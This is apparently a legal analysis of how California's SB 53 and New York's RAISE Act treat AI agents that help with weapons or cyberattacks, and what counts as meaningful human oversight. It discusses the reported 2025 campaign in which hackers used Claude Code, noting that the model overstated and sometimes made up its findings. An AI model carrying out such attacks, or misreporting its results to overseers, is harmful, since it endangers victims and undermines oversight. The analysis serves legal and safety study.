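In a harder version of the case, the user knows no chemistry and contributes only the goal. The agent makes every technical decision, obtains what it needs, directs the equipment and produces the weapon. The user follows the reports and approves each stage, and these approvals still count as meaningful oversight. The agent is the main actor, but "assistance" usually means a smaller part in someone else's work. Few people would say that a builder "assisted" in building a house when the owner only paid for it.

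Under the ordinary law of aiding a crime, a person can help by advice or by acts, such as driving a car or supplying a tool. The helper is usually guilty of the same crime as the person who commits it, so courts seldom need to decide which of them did more. This supports reading "assistance" to include acts in the base case, but it sets no upper limit on what a helper can do.

California's law on suicide is an exception, because aiding a suicide is a separate, lesser crime than murder. LexPlug's *People v. Cleaves*, a summary of a California appeal, explains that supplying the means is aiding, while taking an active part in the act that causes death is murder. The appeal court took this distinction partly from *In re Joseph G*, a juvenile case in which Justice Mosk (1983) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court. A developer could argue by analogy that an agent that does the decisive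 work is acting on its own account rather than assisting.

The analogy does not help the developer much. The decisive act in the suicide cases is the one that causes death, and in the harder version of the weapons case that act is the user's release of the weapon. An agent that makes a weapon and gives it to the user has supplied the means, which counts as aiding under the California cases no matter how much skill or effort it took. The courts in those cases were also choosing between two crimes with very different punishments, and SB 53 involves no such choice.

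The ordinary meaning of "assistance" also supports coverage. A lawyer who prepares and argues an entire case has given the client legal assistance, even if the client did nothing except ask to win. Experts often do nearly all the work because the person they are helping cannot. Their work is still assistance because the goal belongs to someone else, and here the weapon is still the user's project.

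A simpler argument is that an agent that does nearly all the work has also done the design and planning that counted as assistance in the base case. The developer would have to argue that the agent's later work cancelled its earlier help. If so, an agent that did half the project under supervision would fall under the assistance prong, but one that did 95 percent of it under the same supervision would fall under no prong.

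The wording fits least well if the agent also releases the weapon while the user watches and approves, because "assistance in the release" is an odd description of an agent that carries out the release. But the prong covers assistance in the "creation or release" of a weapon, so the agent's help with the creation is enough. The most likely gap in coverage is an agent that receives a finished weapon and only releases it, under close supervision. Even then, a court could find that the agent assisted the person who ordered the attack.

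The acts-included reading is therefore still the better one when the agent does nearly all the work, though by a smaller margin than in the base case. Courts have had little opportunity to decide the question, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and New York's act does not take effect until January 2027.

Until a court rules, each developer has to choose a reading, and the advice-only reading carries more legal risk. If a company relied on it and told the public that its agents posed no catastrophic risk from weapons, it could defend the statement as reasonable and made in good faith. But that defense applies only to false or misleading statements, so it would not excuse a large developer whose framework addressed what its agents can explain but not what they can do.

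## An agent that does routine work or relies on public information

The agent in the base case did a specialist's work. In this variation, an accomplice with the right training designs the weapon, and the agent only answers mail, places orders and keeps the schedule and records. It works day and night for months, handles thousands of messages and rarely makes a mistake. The user still reads its reports and approves each main step.

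Routine work, or work that relies on public information, is assistance if assistance includes acts. It is much less clear that it is "expert-level", a term that neither state defines. When Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The term "expert-level" was introduced later, in the replacement text.

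### What "expert-level" measures

The term could refer to the difficulty of each step. The agent would then fall outside the assistance prong, because almost any adult could write one of these letters or place one of these orders. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that each capability in the definition would once have "required expert-level knowledge". This gives the reading some support, because clerical work has never required such knowledge. But the support is weak, because the committee was describing all three prongs, and theft and assault have never required expert knowledge either.

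A step-by-step test also works badly for agents, which divide large tasks into small ones. Many steps in a skilled project look easy on their own, and much of the skill lies in choosing and ordering them. A strict version of the test could exclude a good part of the design work in the base case.

A court could also judge the operation as a whole by asking whether an experienced professional could have run it any better. For this agent, the answer may be no. The committee's comparison with search engines supports this approach. It wrote that a search engine might point someone toward information about dangerous pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the information and guide the user. However, the statute does not specify the field of expertise, and an expert purchasing manager may know nothing about weapons.

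The term could also mean help with work the user could not have done alone. Two people with jobs could not keep up with this much work, so the agent's help would qualify. The committee's example for biological weapons concerned people with no training, which suggests the committee was thinking about what a model adds to a user's abilities. Similarly, the report by Newsom's expert group found growing evidence that AI models contribute to CBRN risks "for novices", according to a California State Senate press release.

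The table applies the three measures to the routine agent when it works for two groups, and to an agent that does skilled design work for someone who is already an expert.

| Is the help "expert-level"? | Routine agent, two-person group | Routine agent, well-staffed group | Design agent, trained chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the difficulty of each step | No | No | Yes, for the hard steps |
| By the quality of the whole performance | Arguably | Arguably | Yes |
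| By what the user could not have done alone | Yes | No | Perhaps not |

The user's limits are the least convincing measure of whether assistance is "expert-level". The term describes the assistance, not the person who receives it, so the same design should not stop being expert-level because the user is a chemist. The definition also separately requires that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm, which already accounts for how much difference the help made. If "expert-level" measured the same thing, it would add very little.

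Under the best reading of the text, whether assistance is expert-level depends on the quality of the agent's whole performance, as long as that quality comes from skill and not just volume. An agent that sends a thousand letters a day does more than any expert could, but that doesn't make the letters expert work. The federal law on material support similarly defines expert assistance by the specialized knowledge behind it. An agent that only places the orders the accomplice has specified therefore probably falls outside the assistance prong.

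However, the work may not stay routine over several months. Sellers ask questions, items become unavailable, and someone has to decide what to do. If the agent refers every technical question to the accomplice, it is still doing clerical work. If it settles those questions itself, it has taken over part of the accomplice's job, and its help may well be expert-level even though it still spends most of its time on correspondence.

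### Whether purchasing and logistics belong to "creation or release"

The prong covers assistance "in" the creation of a weapon, which probably includes buying supplies, because obtaining materials is part of making almost anything. When the committee described how chatbots had helped students in a classroom exercise, it included help with finding suppliers as well as with the science. A developer could also argue that "creation" means only the physical making of a weapon, so that buying supplies comes too early to count, but this argument is weak.

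SB 53 covers assistance in the creation or release of a weapon but does not mention acquiring, possessing or storing one. The legislature had broader wording available, since section 11418 of California's Penal Code punishes possessing a weapon of mass destruction as well as making one. An agent that helps a group buy a finished weapon or keep one hidden has not assisted in its creation, and has assisted in its release only if the work is connected to a planned attack. Transporting the weapon to its target or scheduling the attack would be assistance in the release.

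Some of the agent's work, such as paying the rent or booking travel for unrelated meetings, may support the group without advancing the weapon. A developer would have a good argument that this work is too remote from the weapon's creation. But placing orders for the project, writing to its suppliers and scheduling its work are all part of creating the weapon. Those tasks fall outside the assistance prong only if they are not expert-level.

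### The gap for supervised routine work

As in the base case, the other two prongs do not apply because the user supervises the agent and the agent obeys. Ordering supplies is also neither a cyberattack nor one of the four listed crimes. An agent could therefore do most of the work on a weapons project without falling under any prong.

A July 2025 letter from industry groups helps explain why the definition leaves out work of this kind. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that the bill covered "widely available capabilities from existing software tools", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which reprinted their letter in its July analysis. Their examples were the ability to "assist in a cyberattack" and to commit a crime with "limited human intervention". Legislators had removed both phrases by September. The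 timing does not prove that the July letter caused the change, but it is better evidence than the groups' September letter. The groups did not include the weapons clause among their examples, perhaps because "expert-level" already excluded what ordinary software could do.

The gap will rarely take a whole model outside the law. Developers assess what a model can do rather than each job it is given. A model that can run a purchasing operation for months can probably also give skilled help with a weapon, so the developer's framework would have to address the model.

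The gap matters more for safeguards and incident reports. A company could block requests for weapons designs, leave agents' purchases unmonitored, and still accurately describe how it manages "catastrophic risk". If an attack then killed more than 50 people, the company could argue that its model had given only clerical help, so the deaths did not result from a catastrophic risk and it had no duty to report them on that ground. The committee seems not to have expected this. In its September analysis, it wrote that developers would have to alert law enforcement if they detected that a model had "helped develop a bioweapon", without specifying that the help had to be expert.

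A developer might reply that the gap is harmless. Anyone can write letters and place orders, so without the agent the group would have done the work itself or hired someone, and the model would not have contributed materially to the attack. *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, supports a demanding reading of "material". It interprets that bill's phrase "materially enabled" as requiring help that was "counterfactually important to the outcome". SB 53's "materially contribute" may require less, but help that a group could easily replace might not meet either standard.

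This reply is persuasive for a group with plenty of staff, but it fails if the group mainly lacks labor or secrecy. Two people may never finish a project with months of paperwork, and anyone they hire might become suspicious and go to the police. An agent that does not recognize the project's purpose, or does not object to it, solves both problems. Its help could determine whether the attack happens, even though none of that help would require expertise.

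The advice to focus on marginal risk helps explain the term "expert-level", but it does not justify excluding an agent that does routine work or relies on public information. Such an agent can add risk because it can negotiate with fifty sellers, track the deliveries and chase the late ones. A search engine can find a seller but cannot do the rest. The committee knew that agents could do this sort of work, since its list of tasks on which people had tested them began with online shopping.

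New York's new office could narrow the gap with a rule that defines "expert-level" by the quality of the agent's work as a whole. Running a complex project to a professional standard, for example, could then count even if each task is simple. The rule could not cover every material contribution, because that would make the statute's "expert-level" requirement meaningless.

### An agent that acts on public information

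The skilled agent in the base case, which does the design itself, might get all its knowledge of the weapon from published sources. Its work can still be expert-level, because human experts also rely mostly on published knowledge and their skill lies in applying it. The remaining obstacle is the public-information exclusion.

In the text that AGORA reproduces, the exclusion covers only risks "from" published information that a model outputs. Under it, a chatbot poses no catastrophic risk by reciting a published method. The user could have found the method elsewhere, and still has to understand it and do the work.

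If an agent carries out a published method, the risk comes mainly from what the agent does. Anyone can read the method, but they would still need a skilled worker willing to follow it. The exclusion mentions only information, so the agent should remain covered.

A developer could argue that everything a language model outputs, including orders and commands, is information because it is text. Even if a court accepted this, the text would also have to be publicly accessible in a similar form, and an order written for a particular seller or a command written for a particular machine usually is not.

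The objection is stronger if the agent's output exactly matches a published document, such as a standard set of instructions that a laboratory machine can run, because the information would then meet the exclusion's test. But the danger comes from running the instructions, and someone who only read them would still need the equipment, materials and skill to use them. To apply the exclusion here, a court would have to treat the risk from an act as a risk from the information that guided it. Almost any competent agent would then be exempt, since most of what it does follows some published method.

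The legislative record does not settle the question, because the committee did not discuss how the exclusion would apply to an agent's actions. Summaries of the law can lead readers to the wrong answer about both agents. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described the exclusion as covering "risks from publicly accessible information", without saying that the model must output the information. That wording could exempt an agent that acts on published knowledge. Goodwin also described the assistance prong as "aiding in the creation or release" of a weapon, which omits "expert-level" and would cover the agent that does routine work.

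### A plan assembled from public sources

A harder case combines public information with work by the agent. The agent reads hundreds of published papers, manuals and catalogs, chooses what is relevant, resolves the contradictions and writes a plan suited to the user's budget and equipment. Nobody has published the plan itself, although every fact in it is public. The user then carries it out without the agent's help.

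Here the agent's output is information, so whether the exclusion applies depends on what a court compares with the public sources. It applies if the court compares each fact separately, but not if the court compares the plan as a whole, because no public source contains anything substantially similar.

The wording favors comparing the whole plan with public information. The information must be accessible "in a substantially similar form", and a collection of separate papers is not similar in form to a finished plan. The statute also refers to "a source", which suggests a single source, although courts often read a singular noun to include the plural.

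The committee's comparison with search engines supports the same conclusion, because it described the danger as a model's ability to "synthesize" information that a search engine could only help someone find. If courts compared each fact separately, the exclusion would leave much of that danger outside the law. But the comparison is not conclusive, because the committee first used it in July, before the bill contained the exclusion, and repeated it in September without explaining how it related to the exclusion. The committee's example also ended with a "previously unknown pathogen", which goes beyond anything a model could assemble from published facts alone.

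SB 1047's "ordinary person" test would have made this case easier to decide, because an ordinary person could not have found and reconciled hundreds of technical papers. One reader of Mowshowitz's guide wanted a much wider exemption, for any information "that could be obtained by a human expert", but may have meant it only for cyberattacks. Applied to weapons, it would have exempted most of what SB 53 covers, because SB 53 treats expert-level help as the danger.

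The agent's plan is covered because a user would otherwise need an expert to select, reconcile and adapt the material. Even when the plan is compared as a whole, some rearrangements of public facts are not covered. A plan that closely follows one published review would still be excluded, and a list of titles with short summaries would probably not be expert-level assistance.

The answer could change if someone posted the plan online and a later model repeated it. The later model's developer could argue that the public website is "a source other than a foundation model", even though a model wrote the plan. The statute does not specify whether the source is the author or the place of publication. If it is the place of publication, the exclusion would grow as people published more of what models write. The statute would still cover an agent that carried out the posted plan.

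## The 2025 AI-run espionage campaign: what counts as human oversight

The users in the earlier cases read every report and approved every main step, which kept their agents outside the autonomous-conduct prong. Many real users will pay less attention. In 2025, a group of hackers ran an espionage campaign in which people supervised an AI agent only occasionally. The campaign is a good test of how much supervision is enough.

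Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort.

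The operators chose the targets and later decided whether to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take and keep. Anthropic's shorter post about the campaign estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for each hacking campaign. The reviews were brief in the full report's two timed examples. In one, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the model worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

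California's legislature had passed SB 53 on September 13, so its members settled the wording without knowing about this case. On the facts Anthropic reported, the campaign did not meet the harm threshold, and SB 53 was not yet in force. But developers now have to consider what would happen if someone used an agent the same way against a power grid.

### Doubts about the figures

The figures all come from Anthropic, which could see how the group used Claude but not what else its members were doing. It inferred the model's share of the work from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. Jen Easterly, a former director of the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that outsiders still did not know "how often humans had to intervene", according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The autonomous-conduct prong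 depends on that fact. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no technical traces for others to check and described only off-the-shelf methods. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared such traces privately with technology firms and research labs.

Klein also told CyberScoop that people had done the hardest part, which was building the software that ran the campaign. After the model listed what it had found about a target, a person had to review the list before the model went on to the next step. He said this was why Anthropic had not called the operation "fully automatic or fully agentic". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* likewise describes the attack as not entirely autonomous, because human hackers were monitoring the agents.

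The number and quality of the reviews matter more to the legal question than the 80 to 90 percent figure. That figure measures how much of the work the model did, but the prong depends on whether anyone was supervising, and an agent could do 99 percent of a job under close supervision or half of it with none. Building the software beforehand also doesn't count as supervising what it later does, although the group did choose the points at which the model had to stop and wait.

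### Whether a few approvals are "meaningful"

Anthropic's descriptions of the campaign support both answers to whether it had human oversight. The report's summary uses the phrase "minimal human oversight", and a later heading uses "human supervision". Anthropic was not interpreting SB 53, so neither phrase is strong evidence of how the law applies.

The approvals were arguably not meaningful, first because Claude worked too fast for anyone to follow. At the peak of the campaign, it made thousands of requests, often several per second. A person who spends two minutes reviewing four hours of work sees little more than the model's own account of it. That account was also unreliable, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. Operators who cannot tell which findings are false have less control than they seem to have.

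However, the operators also had to check the results carefully because of the false findings, which is more than a token overseer would do. Their approvals had real effects, since the model waited for them and an attack would presumably have stopped if an operator had refused. A bank manager who approves a loan after ten minutes with an analyst's file has made a meaningful decision, even though the analyst did nearly all the work. The operators made similar decisions when the operation was about to become more harmful.

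The state could respond that each part of the campaign should be judged separately, since the statute doesn't specify how much "conduct" to judge at once. In the data example, a person reviewed the work only after the model had collected and sorted the information. If a court treated the collection and sorting as a separate theft, it could find that nobody had supervised that theft. But every agent acts alone between human checks, so this approach would bring almost any agent within the prong. The statute names "a cyberattack" as the relevant conduct, which suggests judging the attack as a whole.

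By Anthropic's account, the campaign therefore probably falls outside the autonomous-conduct prong, even though Klein called it "the most autonomous misuse we've seen". The conclusion would be different if the operators had approved each stage without reading anything.

A developer will often find this hard to establish. Its logs may show that an agent paused for six minutes and then received permission to continue, but not whether anyone read the agent's report in between. This matters less when the developer assesses risks in advance, because it only has to foresee that some users will leave their agents unattended. After an attack, however, it has only days to decide whether it must report the harm as the result of a catastrophic risk.

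### Whether all three must be absent

A house with "no heating, water or electricity" lacks all three. Read the same way, the prong applies only when meaningful oversight, meaningful intervention and meaningful supervision are all absent, so any one of them takes the agent outside it.

The state might argue that the absence of any one of oversight, intervention or supervision is enough, which would bring many more agents within the prong. But a careful supervisor who sees nothing to correct never intervenes, so this reading would count an agent that worked perfectly under constant observation as unsupervised, which can hardly be what the legislature meant.

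"Meaningful" should apply to all three nouns. If it applied only to "oversight", any human intervention, even restarting a crashed program, would take an agent's conduct outside the prong.

The California Legislature did not define "oversight", "intervention", "supervision" or "cyberattack". In ordinary use, oversight means watching with the power to act, intervention means stepping in, and supervision means directing the work as it proceeds. Summaries of the law often keep only one of these three terms. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mentions only "meaningful human oversight", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* mentions only "meaningful human intervention". The second summary could mislead a developer, because an agent whose user watches it closely but never steps in would be covered under that summary but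 not under the statute.

### Whether a wrongdoer's supervision counts

The assistance prong applies when a person directs an agent through skilled weapons work, no matter who counts as a supervisor. For cyberattacks, the result can depend entirely on who counts. A supervisor who wants the attack to succeed counts under the any-human reading, but under the protective reading the supervisor must be trying to prevent harm.

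The protective reading fits the usual reason for human oversight, which is that a person may notice a danger and stop it. A hacker who approves the next stage of an attack moves the attack forward instead. SB 53 also uses "oversight" in this protective sense where it requires large developers to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use.

The legislature's concern about AI-enabled hacking also supports this reading. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that state-sponsored groups could use models to launch large attacks on critical infrastructure. Such professional groups are likely to supervise their agents, and under the any-human reading, their supervision would exclude the attack from the prong.

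But the oversight prong refers only to a "human", whereas the evasion prong refers to the "frontier developer or user", so the drafters could specify particular people when they wanted to. They also treated a user's control of a model as significant whether or not the user was honest.

The protective reading would also leave the autonomy wording with little effect. An agent used for extortion or murder rarely has a supervisor guarding against harm, so nearly every such crime would qualify. The wording would exclude only harm that got past someone who was trying to prevent it. For cyberattacks, this reading would restore much of the coverage that legislators removed in September 2025.

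The any-human reading is therefore better, although a court faced with a disastrous attack might be tempted to adopt the protective reading. New York's new office could also try to adopt the protective reading by rule, because the act doesn't define "meaningful" and the office may need to interpret the word to apply it. Developers would object that the office was removing a limit the legislature had chosen.

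If the protective reading prevailed, a developer might claim that its own monitoring counts as oversight, since the monitoring is meant to prevent harm. Anthropic's systems eventually detected the espionage campaign, and its staff spent the next ten days investigating and banning accounts as they found them. But automated detection is not human oversight, and investigators cannot oversee an account they have not yet found. Monitoring should count only once a person is watching the particular agent and can stop it. Otherwise, almost any attack through a monitored service would fall outside the prong.

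### Privacy rules and the EU AI Act

Other laws have had to separate real human involvement from a formality. California's closest example is in section 7001 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), which state officials approved in the same month that SB 53 became law. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about consumers. Technology does so if a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the test for such involvement. The human reviewer must:

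- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyze the output, along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

The espionage group's operators would probably pass this test when they gave approval. They seem to have understood the results, they reviewed them, and they could refuse to continue. Easterly's doubts apply mainly to the second requirement, because nobody outside the group knows what else the operators looked at. The operators would fail the test in the hours between approvals, but the model was not making the main decisions then.

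The agency also narrowed its rules as it revised them. The October 2024 draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision. The final rules omit this, so they no longer cover a tool that only helps a human decide. SB 53 lost its coverage of help with cyberattacks in much the same way. The change is easier to defend for privacy, because an applicant has some protection against a bad computer recommendation if a loan officer really reviews it. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, explains that consumers can opt out only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces the human decision.

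Similarly, Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Under Dutch guidance on the article, human involvement is sufficient only if it is meaningful "rather than a token gesture", according to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance*. This distinction is also useful for SB 53, because a user who clicks "approve" without reading is only nominally involved.

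Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further by stating the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. A skilled hacker could do most of these things, but the hacker's supervision would not be the kind Article 14 describes, because its aim is to cause harm. If SB 53 had stated a similar purpose, the protective reading would be much stronger.

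All these rules assume that the overseer wants a safe or fair result, or answers to someone who does, so a competent and attentive overseer makes the system safer. When the overseer is a malicious user, competence and attention make the attack more likely to succeed. Under the California privacy test, an expert hacker who studies every report would provide better human involvement than a careless beginner. If courts used that test to interpret SB 53, the expert's more dangerous operation would fall more clearly outside the autonomous-conduct prong.

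The test would also have an odd effect on weapons work. The user in the base case has no training in chemistry and may not be able to interpret a technical report. A court that required that skill could find that a trained chemist's approvals were meaningful but the user's approvals of the same work were not. SB 53 mentions no qualifications for the human, and a person without training can still understand enough to change the goal, delay the work or end it. The privacy test is better evidence of what "meaningful" excludes, such as approval without review, than of how much an overseer has to know.

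### The gap for supervised cyberattacks

The assistance prong does not cover cyberattacks. If a user meaningfully supervises an agent throughout a cyberattack, only the evasion prong could apply, even if the attack shuts down a hospital system and kills hundreds of people.

Under the statute's second prong, an attack on a power grid counts only if nobody meaningfully supervises the model. Some descriptions of the law obscure this condition. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives three examples of catastrophic risk: designing new biological weapons, orchestrating large attacks on infrastructure, and carrying out harmful actions without meaningful human oversight. Because the last two are listed separately, a reader could easily conclude that an attack on a power grid counts whether or not anyone supervises the model.

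The gap affects a developer's risk assessments less than its incident reports. A model that can do most of an attack between approvals could probably do much of it without them, and attackers could replace the human reviewer with a program that approves every step. Anthropic described Claude's false findings as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, so more reliable models would give attackers less reason to keep checking. A developer that foresees this has to treat unattended cyberattacks as a possible catastrophic risk. But after a real attack with a supervised agent, the developer could argue that it need not report the harm, just as it could if the agent had given only clerical help.

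Some supervised hacking could still fall under the assistance prong. The 2025 campaign's targets included chemical manufacturers, although Anthropic did not suggest that the group wanted weapons. If a user directed an agent to break into such a company and steal information needed for a chemical weapon, the theft would be part of creating the weapon, and the agent's skilled work would count as expert-level assistance.

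### Four levels of supervision for weapons work

The autonomy wording works the same way when an agent pursues a weapon. The table applies the any-human reading to four levels of supervision.

| The person's role | Is meaningful oversight, intervention and supervision absent? |
|---|---|
| Approves every step | No, unless the approvals are a formality |
| Approves the work at milestones | Probably not |
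| Gives one instruction and has no further contact | Probably yes |
| Gives no instruction for the weapons work and does not monitor it | Yes |

More approvals do not always mean more supervision. A user who clicks through 500 requests in an hour may understand less about what the agent is doing than one who spends ten minutes on each of five reports. If the user approves the 500 requests without considering them, the agent may be working without meaningful oversight.

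The espionage group also used approval at milestones, so the same reasoning applies. The person must see enough to make a decision, and the agent must wait for that decision or at least obey it. An agent that sends reports without waiting is harder to classify. A user who reads the reports and could stop the work is probably exercising oversight, even if the user never replies. If the user doesn't read them, the power to stop the agent has no practical effect.

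A single instruction probably doesn't count as meaningful intervention, because the prong concerns the human's role while the model is "engaging in conduct", and an instruction comes before the conduct begins. The developer's best argument is that giving the order was a meaningful intervention, but if one instruction were enough, the prong would cover little except agents that acted on their own initiative. The committee's reference to minimal prompting also suggests that it had in mind agents given a few instructions as well as those given none.

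A long, detailed instruction somewhat strengthens the developer's argument, because the user might set limits in advance and tell the agent to stop under certain conditions. This is a form of control, but nobody is present to notice whether the agent follows the limits or whether they still make sense. The autonomy wording therefore probably begins to fit somewhere between approval at milestones and a single instruction, when no person is both following the work and able to change it.

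Even beyond that point, an unattended agent that spends a month designing a chemical weapon meets only the autonomy requirement, because designing a weapon is not one of the listed acts.

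## A weapons agent that works alone

An agent that makes a weapon on its own falls under the provision on conduct without human oversight only if it also commits a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

In the cases below, nobody oversees the agent once it starts work. The cases differ in who wanted the weapon, what the agent had been told, and what the weapon damaged.

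### The "committed by a human" test

An AI agent cannot commit murder under current law, because criminal law places duties on persons. California and New York instead consider whether a human who did what the model did would have committed the crime. Cullen O'Keefe calls this the "Fictive Approach" in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025). This approach lets people describe an agent's conduct as unlawful without giving the agent any legal status, much as lawyers can discuss whether a king immune from prosecution has broken the law.

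O'Keefe would prefer laws that place real duties on agents, partly because agents may soon do things no human could, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once or delegating work to copies of themselves, and a jury would then struggle to imagine a human doing the same. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not punish agents. The imagined crime only helps determine whether the developer has a catastrophic risk to manage and report. Other common objections to treating an AI system as a criminal therefore have less force here, such as the point in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) that it is unclear what punishment means for an agent without a body.

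The imagined human's state of mind is a harder problem. The same act can be murder, manslaughter or an innocent accident, depending on what the person knew and intended, and neither law specifies what the imagined human knows or intends.

A court could ignore state of mind and look only at the outward act. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law review article on designing agents to obey the law, suggests a version of this for some purposes, because the public should care more about whether agents do harm than about whether they are morally to blame. That version still depends on whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. It is a proposal for new rules and fits the enacted text poorly, because the text refers to "the crime of murder", and a killing without the required state of mind is not murder.

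Alternatively, a court could presume that the agent had whatever state of mind a person would normally have when doing the same thing. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), a bill on liability for AI systems, takes this approach. It compares the system with "an adult human of sound mind" and lets the developer rebut the presumption. Christopher Gilrein (2026) of TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the presumption "improperly anthropomorphizes" systems that have no intent, knowledge or purpose. California's and New York's laws also use the comparison with a human, but they don't include the presumption.

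Under the best reading, the imagined human has the agent's instructions, information and apparent goals, and a state of mind is inferred from them. Juries already make this kind of inference about human defendants, whose minds they cannot read. O'Keefe and colleagues list evidence that could be used for an agent, including its instructions, the data it received while working and its written reasoning. They also warn that written reasoning may not accurately reflect how a model reached its decision, so the absence of a guilty thought in the record proves little. This reading answers most of Gilrein's objection because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent really has a mind.

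### The four crimes in each state

The table gives the main forms of each crime.

| Crime | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Unlawful killing with malice, which includes conscious disregard for human life | Killing with intent, or through recklessness that shows depraved indifference to human life |
| Assault | An unlawful attempt to injure someone, with the present ability to do so | Causing physical injury with intent or through recklessness, or in some cases through criminal negligence |
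| Extortion | Obtaining property or something else of value, with the victim's consent, through wrongful force or fear | A form of larceny: obtaining property through certain threats |
| Theft | Stealing, including by false pretense | Larceny: wrongfully taking, obtaining or withholding property, with intent to deprive the owner of it or appropriate it |

Murder law differs little between the two states. In California, Public.Law's *Penal Code section 188* defines malice as either express, meaning a deliberate intention to kill, or implied. Conscious disregard for life is enough, according to the law firm Shouse Law Group, so a killing can be murder even if nobody planned it.

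Assault differs much more. California's definition, unchanged since 1872, calls assault an "unlawful attempt", so nobody has to be hurt (Justia, *CA Penal Code § 240*, 2024). In the leading case, *People v. Williams*, a man fired what he called a warning shot into the wheel well of a rival's truck while the rival crouched about a foot and a half away. The shot hit nobody, but a jury convicted him of assault with a firearm. Justice Brown (2001) wrote for the majority of the California Supreme Court that assault does not require an intent to injure, but the person must actually know the facts that make injury the probable and direct result of the act. It is not enough that the person was reckless or should have known those facts.

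New York's basic assault offense, unlike California's, requires an actual injury, but it can be committed with a less culpable state of mind. Recklessness is enough, and so is criminal negligence if the person uses a deadly weapon or dangerous instrument, according to the New York State Senate's *Assault in the third degree* (2014). The offense is only a misdemeanor, but the RAISE Act refers to "assault" without specifying a degree, so even the least serious form could satisfy the test.

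Extortion and theft matter less for weapons work, although an agent might threaten to release a weapon unless someone pays. California's *Penal Code section 518*, as published by Public.Law, defines extortion as "obtaining" something through force or fear. New York's larceny statute also requires obtaining property, so a threat that nobody gives in to is at most an attempt in either state.

Neither law specifies whose definitions of the four crimes apply. SB 1047 and New York's S. 6953-B tied their much wider lists of crimes to their own state's penal law, but the enacted texts refer to no code. Presumably, each state's courts would use that state's definitions. However, New York copied its list from California, and it fits New York's code awkwardly. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 155.05* treats both extortion and false pretenses as ways of committing larceny, so New York did not need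 to name them separately.

A court might therefore give the four words a general meaning that does not depend on either code. The U.S. Supreme Court did this in 1990 with the word "burglary" in a federal sentencing law. A developer might also propose applying the law of the place where the harm occurred, which could be another state or country. The choice makes little difference when an agent deliberately kills many people, because that is murder almost everywhere, but it can decide the outcome when the agent has been deceived or nobody is hurt.

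Both states have separate crimes for weapons of mass destruction, but none of them is on the list. According to the copy on FindLaw, California's section 11418 covers making or possessing such a weapon and using biotechnology to create new or more virulent pathogens for an attack. New York's offenses are narrower. Article 490 of its Penal Law punishes possessing a chemical or biological weapon only if the possessor intends to kill or seriously injure people. An agent that worked alone for a year building a stockpile would have done what California treats as a serious crime, but that would not by itself satisfy the autonomous-conduct prong in either state.

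### One instruction and many deaths

Suppose a person tells an agent to make a chemical weapon and release it in a crowded place, and then has no further contact with the agent. It does both, and hundreds of people die.

Both prongs probably apply. The agent gave expert-level assistance with the person's project. The release would have been murder if a human had carried it out, since someone who followed that instruction would have intended to kill. It would still be murder even though California has separate weapons crimes. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 189* lists a weapon of mass destruction among the means that make a murder first-degree, so the legislature expected prosecutors to charge such killings as murder.

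The developer's best arguments are that the instruction was a meaningful human intervention and that an agent that does everything itself is not assisting anyone. Both are weak, and each undermines the other, because to escape both prongs the developer would have to show that the person was involved enough to count as intervening but not enough for the agent to be helping with the person's project.

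The case is harder to decide if the agent makes the weapon and the person collects and releases it. The assistance prong still applies, but the agent's own conduct is now making and handing over a weapon, which is not on the list. The best argument for coverage relies on accomplice law, because an agent told what the weapon was for did what a human accomplice to murder does. The developer could reply that the person committed the murder and the agent only manufactured something. It could also cite section 188, which bars a court from attributing malice to someone "based solely on his or her participation in a crime". But an instruction that made the purpose plain is evidence of more than participation. If the agent was told only to make the weapon, the argument for coverage is weak.

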